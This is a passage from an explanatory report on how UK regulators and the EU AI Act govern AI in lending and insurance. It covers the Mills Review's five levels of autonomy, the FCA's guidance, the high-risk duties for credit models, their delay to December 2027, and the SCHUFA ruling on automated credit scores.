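- By the end of 2026, the FCA should publish comprehensive, practical guidance on how consumer protection and individual accountability rules apply to AI.
- The Bank of England and the FCA should run stress tests based on an AI-related shock.
- The Treasury should use its powers to bring major AI and cloud suppliers under direct oversight as "critical third parties". It had designated none in the first year of that regime.

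The committee's evidence was mostly about what could go wrong. It didn't include a count of customers AI had harmed, which would have been hard to get.

The committee published the replies in a special report on 16 April. All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label, according to FIN.'s *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026). They said that existing rules already apply to AI and that they would step in where the risks justified it. The Treasury did agree that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

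The regulators were right that AI is already regulated. But a manager can know that the law requires "reasonable steps" and still not know whether to test a loan model monthly or yearly, or which groups to test it for. The FCA largely accepted this point when it promised a paper with examples of good and poor practice.

### The Mills Review's five levels of autonomy

The FCA's board had meanwhile asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, how AI might change retail finance by 2030. His review appeared on 6 July 2026. It drew on 140 written submissions and, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes five levels of autonomy according to what is left for the human to do. The lending examples here are invented, and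 the last column gives his view of how well the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime cope:

| Level | Human's role | Example in lending | The two regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises an application on request | Work well |
| 2 | Collaborator | An employee and AI assess affordability together | Work well |
| 3 | Consultant | AI recommends refusal and an employee decides | Work, if the employee really challenges the AI |
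| 4 | Approver | AI prepares the refusal and an employee signs it off | Harder to apply |
| 5 | Observer | AI refuses loans within set limits and employees watch the results | Under pressure |

At level 5, the firm may find it hard to show that a person had meaningful control, or that customers understood and agreed to what the AI was doing. Customers may lose money before anyone notices.

Other rules become harder to apply earlier. Operational resilience rules, which require firms to keep important services running, get harder to apply at level 1 because many firms depend on the same few AI suppliers. At level 2, it starts to become unclear what the FCA regulates, and at level 3, where financial guidance ends and regulated advice begins.

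Mills concludes that the framework is sound and should be adapted rather than replaced. Respondents wanted to know how to apply it and didn't ask for a different system. Their answers are useful evidence about firms, though most firms would be expected to prefer familiar rules to new ones. He also sees an advantage in personal accountability, because a firm may treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a manager who could be punished personally is less likely to do so.

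The five levels make the problem look more distant for lending than it is. A conventional credit model that automatically refuses small loans already fits the description of level 5, because it acts within limits while employees monitor the results. Some euro-area banks told the ECB in 2025 that they work this way. If Mills is right about where the strain begins, some lenders probably reached that point before AI agents existed.

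### AI platforms outside the FCA's reach

The FCA regulates activities, such as giving personal investment advice as a business, and the Treasury decides which activities count. Someone who asks a bank's investment adviser what to do with £10,000 gets a regulated service and can complain to the ombudsman, but a person who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini may get an equally personal answer without that right. About 26% of consumers trust general-purpose tools like these for financial advice, and few realise that the usual routes to redress won't apply. General consumer law may sometimes help.

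Regulated firms complain that the boundary is unfair to them too, because they can't give the same personalised help without meeting the FCA's rules on advice. The imbalance could grow if AI companies start taking referral fees or selling prominent placement in their answers.

Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Review the boundary of regulation within three to six months, and consider asking the government for stronger powers over technology companies.
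2. Coordinate better with other authorities, and prepare a joint response to AI failures that hit many firms at once.
3. Track how autonomous firms' AI becomes, and clarify what the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime require as it does.
4. Build up the FCA's AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator, so that the FCA can assess models for itself.
5. Lead work on how AI agents prove whom they act for, what they may do and who is liable.
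6. Use AI in supervision to spot patterns across firms, with human supervisors still deciding when to intervene.
7. Develop a trusted public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

The third and sixth would help the 300 refused applicants most. The third would require firms to produce better evidence of how customers fare, and the sixth would let the FCA compare approval rates between lenders without waiting for complaints. But the FCA would need data on who applied and who was refused, and would have to decide which gaps were unfair.

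### What the FCA has done since July

The FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement* on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. Its examples come from supervision, talks with firms and the AI Lab. They are meant to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* that the FCA's concerns include "overreliance" on these providers.

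The paper was published before the committee's deadline, but lawyers disagree about what it means for firms. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that it sheds little light on what the FCA expects, and sees a gap in senior managers' accountability. In Law360 UK's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, other lawyers say firms should expect tougher supervision and enforcement because the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 firms. If they are all correct, managers could face penalties under standards they find unclear. That is a drawback of general rules, although a bank that ignored its own monitoring report for eight months could hardly blame unclear standards.

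On 24 November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in finance. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026), firms must be open with customers about these agents. By including technology companies, the FCA began to address the gap that Mills described, but its rules still bind those companies only when they carry out regulated activities. His deadline for the review of the boundary of regulated activities is 6 January 2027.

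The Senior Managers Regime is also changing, mainly to make it less burdensome. The regulators published final rules in April 2026, and the government wants to cut the time limit for approving a senior manager from three months to two, according to its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*.

### Whether anyone has paid a penalty

There is no well-known case of a UK regulator fining a firm or a manager because an AI system treated customers unfairly. The nearest precedents, such as Abarca's fine, involve ordinary technology. In 2024 the FCA also fined Starling Bank £29 million after finding, among other failures, that its automated system had for years checked customers against only part of the sanctions list. So regulators can use general rules to penalise a firm for a faulty automated system, at least when the fault is as clear as an incomplete list.

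The lack of AI cases is weak evidence that firms treat customers well. The Consumer Duty is little more than three years old, and FCA investigations often take years. Supervisors also settle many problems in private, so a firm that withdraws a bad model and repays its customers may never appear in a public notice. Braidwood reports that the FCA intends to act on "egregious failures". If so, smaller failures won't lead to penalties even when the FCA knows about them.

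It also doesn't prove that the rules are ineffective, since managers may have taken more care because they could be fined personally. But lenders can't learn from private settlements what the FCA considers unfair. They would learn more about the limits of the Consumer Duty from one published decision on a biased loan model than from another set of examples.

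## The EU AI Act's rules for credit scoring and insurance pricing

British regulators declined to write special rules for AI, but the European Union passed a binding law. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and covers the whole economy. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed duties for those it classes as high-risk, and places few or no requirements on most others. Two financial uses are high-risk: judging whether individuals are creditworthy, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The duties for both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027.

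### Which models are high-risk

According to its preamble, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the Act includes credit scores because they determine people's access to money, housing, electricity and phone services, and because they may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

The list of high-risk uses is short, so the EU's executive has been drafting explanations of it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would draw the line roughly as follows:

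| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | Scoring an individual for a mortgage, consumer loan or higher card limit | Scoring a company; scoring only for travel loans or premium credit cards |
| Interest rates | One system that scores borrowers and sets their rates | A separate system that only sets rates |
| Life and health insurance | Accepting customers, setting terms and premiums | Deciding claims |
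| Other insurance | None | Car and home insurance |
| Fraud | Fraud checks built into a life or health pricing system | Systems meant mainly to detect financial fraud |

Some of these distinctions are hard to justify from the customer's point of view. Someone who borrows €10,000 for three years pays about €3,200 more interest at 24% than at 6%. Yet a model that only sets the rate isn't classed as high-risk, even if it uses the borrower's credit score.

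The fraud exception is also broad. A system that looks for forged payslips isn't classed as high-risk, even if the bank uses its output to assess the application. An applicant with a genuine payslip could therefore be refused a loan because of a false alarm, without the Act's protections. Legislators had some reason for caution, since detailed explanations can help fraudsters. But the exception also removes the duties to use accurate data and provide human oversight, which wouldn't help fraudsters.

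The Commission is stricter about attempts to avoid the rules. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a credit model off the high-risk list. The Commission would also treat several linked AI agents as one system if they influence a high-risk decision together. An agent that collects payslips and feeds them to a loan model could fall under the Act, although the American guidance on models excludes it.

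The Act may not cover older models at all. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) quotes Commission guidance that places some uses of established methods, such as logistic regression, outside the definition of AI. Many traditional credit scorecards use logistic regression. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*, a law firm's guide, warns that whether a scorecard counts as AI depends on the facts, such as whether the bank combines the formula with automated inference. Two banks could therefore refuse the same applicant for the same reason, and perhaps only the one using the newer method would have any duties under the Act.

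The Commission's draft can't settle these points. A companion chapter, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### One credit model under the Act

Suppose a German bank builds a loan model out of decision trees, using the records of 50,000 past borrowers, and plans to launch it in March 2028. Because the bank both develops and uses the model, it has a developer's duties and a user's duties under the Act (text in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*). If it bought the model, the supplier would have most of the developer's duties.

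As the developer, the bank must identify and reduce the model's risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the model is in use. It must also test the model against measures it chose in advance. By contrast, the current American guidance on model risk concerns risks to banks' finances.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the bank has to check it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 borrowers had recently moved to Germany, and the model predicted 20 defaults among them but only 12 happened. A difference that small could be chance, so the bank can't tell from its own records whether the model overestimates this group's risk. With 5,000 recent arrivals and the same rates, the model would have predicted 200 defaults against 120 actual ones, which would be very hard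 to explain by chance. The bank has to identify data gaps such as this shortage of recent arrivals and decide how to address them, perhaps by adding credit bureau data.

The bank also has to:

- write technical documentation before the launch, and make the model log its own activity
- design the model so that employees can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it
- state how accurate the model is, and protect it against errors and tampering.

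A bank checks its own compliance with the Act and signs a declaration. The Act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems, but not for credit or insurance models.

As the model's user, the bank must assess how the model could affect fundamental rights before launching it. The assessment covers whom the model affects, how it could harm them, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank must send the results to the authority. This duty applies to lenders and to life and health insurers, but not to most other private companies that use high-risk AI.

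Once the model is in use, trained staff must oversee it, and the bank must monitor it, keep its logs and tell applicants that AI is involved. A refused applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. American lenders have a more specific duty to give reasons for a refusal.

The Act sets no limit on how much outcomes can differ between groups. If a bank approves 62% of applicants from one ethnic group and 50% from another, under the Act it can examine the gap, document its reasons and keep using the model. Discrimination law determines whether the gap is lawful. EU directives ban discrimination by ethnic origin and sex in access to services, and national laws often protect other groups.

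European lenders have had trouble measuring such gaps because data protection law restricts the use of information about ethnicity. The AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use this information to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that permission to firms that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. This removes a legal obstacle, but banks still have to collect the information or estimate it.

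### Who enforces the duties

National authorities, not the ECB, enforce these duties. For banks and insurers, this is normally the national financial supervisor, which in Germany is BaFin. BaFin already checks whether firms use banned practices and whether customers know when they are talking to a chatbot, according to banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking*, a consultancy's guide.

From December 2027, these authorities will be able to order a bank to correct or withdraw a high-risk model. The maximum fine for neglecting the duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

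The maximum fine could deter a large bank. Suppose a biased input earns €10 million and the authority has a 10% chance of detecting it. For a bank with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million and the expected fine is €30 million, so using the input would lose money on average. For a lender with revenue of €200 million, the maximum is €15 million and the expected fine is €1.5 million, so using it would still be profitable on average. These figures overstate the deterrent, since authorities rarely start with the maximum and would have to prove that the lender neglected a duty, not merely that a gap existed.

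Legislators also tried to avoid making banks do the same work twice:

| Duty | How far existing financial rules count |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Following the rules on internal governance is enough, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and reports of serious incidents |
| Monitoring by the bank as user | Following the rules on internal governance is enough |
| Documentation and logs | The bank can keep them with its existing records |
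| Risk management | The bank can combine it with its existing process |
| Data quality, human oversight, accuracy | No general shortcut |

In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, published a comparison of the Act with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. Hogan Lovells replies that the two sets of rules don't fit together perfectly, and that satisfying a prudential supervisor doesn't automatically satisfy the Act. The law firm is right, because a bank's validators can confirm that total defaults match the prediction without comparing results across ethnic groups.

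The division also affects internal capital models. In the Commission's draft, a system that only calculates the bank's capital isn't high-risk, but one that also scores applicants is.

### EIOPA's opinion on other insurance models

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to car and home insurers, so EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, issued an opinion in 2025 explaining how older insurance law applies to their AI. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, also covers claims handling and fraud detection. It creates no new requirements.

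Insurers should make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data, monitor results, and keep enough records to reproduce the model. Customers who ask should get a plain explanation of how AI influenced a decision that matters to them. An insurer's ordinary complaints procedure is normally enough for redress. If a supplier won't disclose how its model works, the insurer should make up for the missing information with contract terms, outside audits or its own tests.

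EIOPA, which is more specific about proxies than many authorities, says an insurer should remove a proxy unless using it is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim. In an example EIOPA takes from earlier Commission guidance on sex discrimination, a car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive such cars more often. It may not base the price on the driver's height or weight, which also reveal sex but have little to do with driving.

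EIOPA, however, lets insurers choose how to measure fairness. In an annex, it lists several measures, including equal rates of favourable decisions and equal error rates, and warns that some conflict with the traditional idea that customers with the same risk should pay the same price. It says insurers should pick the measures that best suit their business. EIOPA's caution is understandable, since Colorado's regulator tried to prescribe a test and still hasn't adopted one, but this approach lets an insurer choose the measure that makes it look best.

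The opinion leaves out life and health insurance pricing to avoid overlap with the Act. Because legislators delayed the Act's duties, this pricing, which they considered the most sensitive, has less specific guidance for now than car insurance pricing. General insurance law still applies to both.

### Standards that industry helps to write

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data, but doesn't specify how accurate or how representative. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission requests them from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies whose committees include many experts from companies. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a firm following it complies with the duties it covers. A firm can choose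 another method, but has to prove that it works.

The EU AI Act builds co-regulation into binding law. Legislators set the duties, and industry helps write the detailed standard. Banks check their own compliance first, and a public authority can punish them if they break the rules.

Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI exists so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems in any sector. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Official Journal listed the standard that month and that the others were still in development. Banks probably need this standard less than other firms do, because complying with their existing governance rules already satisfies most of the duty it covers. They have more use for the unfinished standards on bias, accuracy and human oversight.

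Supporters of the system can point out that officials lack the expertise to write hundreds of pages on testing software, and that the Commission decides which standards to request and whether to accept them. Consumers also have some say. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that the consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

The main criticism is that some technical choices are really choices about values. If two groups repay at different rates, a model that predicts repayment perfectly would pass a standard that compares error rates but could fail one that compares approval rates. A committee that chooses between these standards is choosing what fairness means for borrowers, yet few borrowers will ever hear of it. Most charities also can't afford to send experts to years of meetings, as companies can. Consumer groups can take part, as ANEC does,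 but that doesn't mean they can outvote the firms.

The defence is strong for matters such as log formats, where firms know more and have little reason to cheat, but much weaker for fairness. Legislators could have chosen the fairness measure themselves and left the statistics to the committees.

### Why the duties were delayed

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The Commission also missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on what counts as high-risk, publishing the draft on 19 May (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Many governments were slow to appoint authorities.

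The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, as part of a package called the digital omnibus. It argued that the lack of standards, guidance and authorities would significantly raise firms' costs. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 large European companies had called for a longer pause of two years. Parliament and the member states' governments then agreed to a 16-month delay. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started.

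The Commission's original plan was riskier than the final text, which sets fixed dates. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027. Committees with many industry experts would therefore have had some influence over when the law began to bind industry.

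There was a good case for some delay, since a bank that spent heavily on compliance in 2026 might have had to start again when the standards appeared. But banks can compare approval rates between groups without a harmonised standard, as Relman Colfax did for Upstart in 2021. Parliament could have started the simpler duties on time, such as impact assessments and explanations, and postponed the ones that depend most on technical standards.

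A credit model that a bank launches before 2 December 2027 doesn't have to comply until the bank significantly changes the model's design. This exemption was in the original Act, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the omnibus clarified it. The German bank could avoid the duties by launching four months earlier, but it would then have a reason to put off major improvements, including a redesign that would make the model fairer.

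*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act.

### The SCHUFA judgment and other limits in force

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already protects borrowers by restricting decisions that seriously affect them and that a computer makes alone. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the borrower's explicit consent. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the borrower can demand human review and contest the decision.

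SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued that this didn't apply to its scores, because it only calculated them and lenders made the decisions. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to delete some of her data. It explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and the Hesse data protection authority declined to act.

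In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected the argument of the credit agency SCHUFA and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step counted, applicants could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which could, would have no duty to. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, stresses that the GDPR's restrictions now apply to the agency as well as the lender.

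The judgment didn't ban credit scores. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), a law firm's summary, explains that the German court still had to decide whether national law provided a valid exception. A lender can also stay outside the ruling by giving the score less weight. If 1,000 applicants have poor scores, a lender that refuses 990 of them clearly draws strongly on the score, but one that checks their income and accepts 300 probably doesn't.

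There is little public evidence of what lenders changed. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score* warned that agencies' business models were under great strain and that firms relying on the scores could be affected. Such advice gave lenders a reason to add a human reviewer or other data, but a reviewer who approves nearly every automated refusal changes the paperwork and few of the decisions.

A second judgment, from February 2025, may help refused applicants more. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that people in this position must be able to understand which of their data the check used and how. Handing over a formula isn't enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might be. A refused borrower could use that to decide whether to pay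 down a card or correct a mistake.

The AI Act's ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025, also limits lenders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that ordinary credit scoring is allowed if it uses relevant financial data and doesn't treat people disproportionately. A lender that lowered applicants' scores for unrelated social behaviour could break the ban.

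### Evidence before December 2027

Nobody can yet measure how the high-risk duties affect customers, because no bank has to comply with them. EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) found that 92% of EU banks were using AI. That figure indicates how many banks the Act could affect, but it doesn't measure refusals, explanations or gaps between groups. In August 2027, two years after publishing its opinion, EIOPA plans to review how national supervisors apply it. The review may show whether supervisors are consistent, but not necessarily whether premiums became fairer.

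Because existing models are exempt, researchers could eventually compare models launched just before the deadline with those launched just after it. This comparison could mislead, since banks with the weakest models have the most reason to launch early. Following the same banks over time would be more reliable, but supervisors would have to start collecting approval rates and complaint results before the duties begin.
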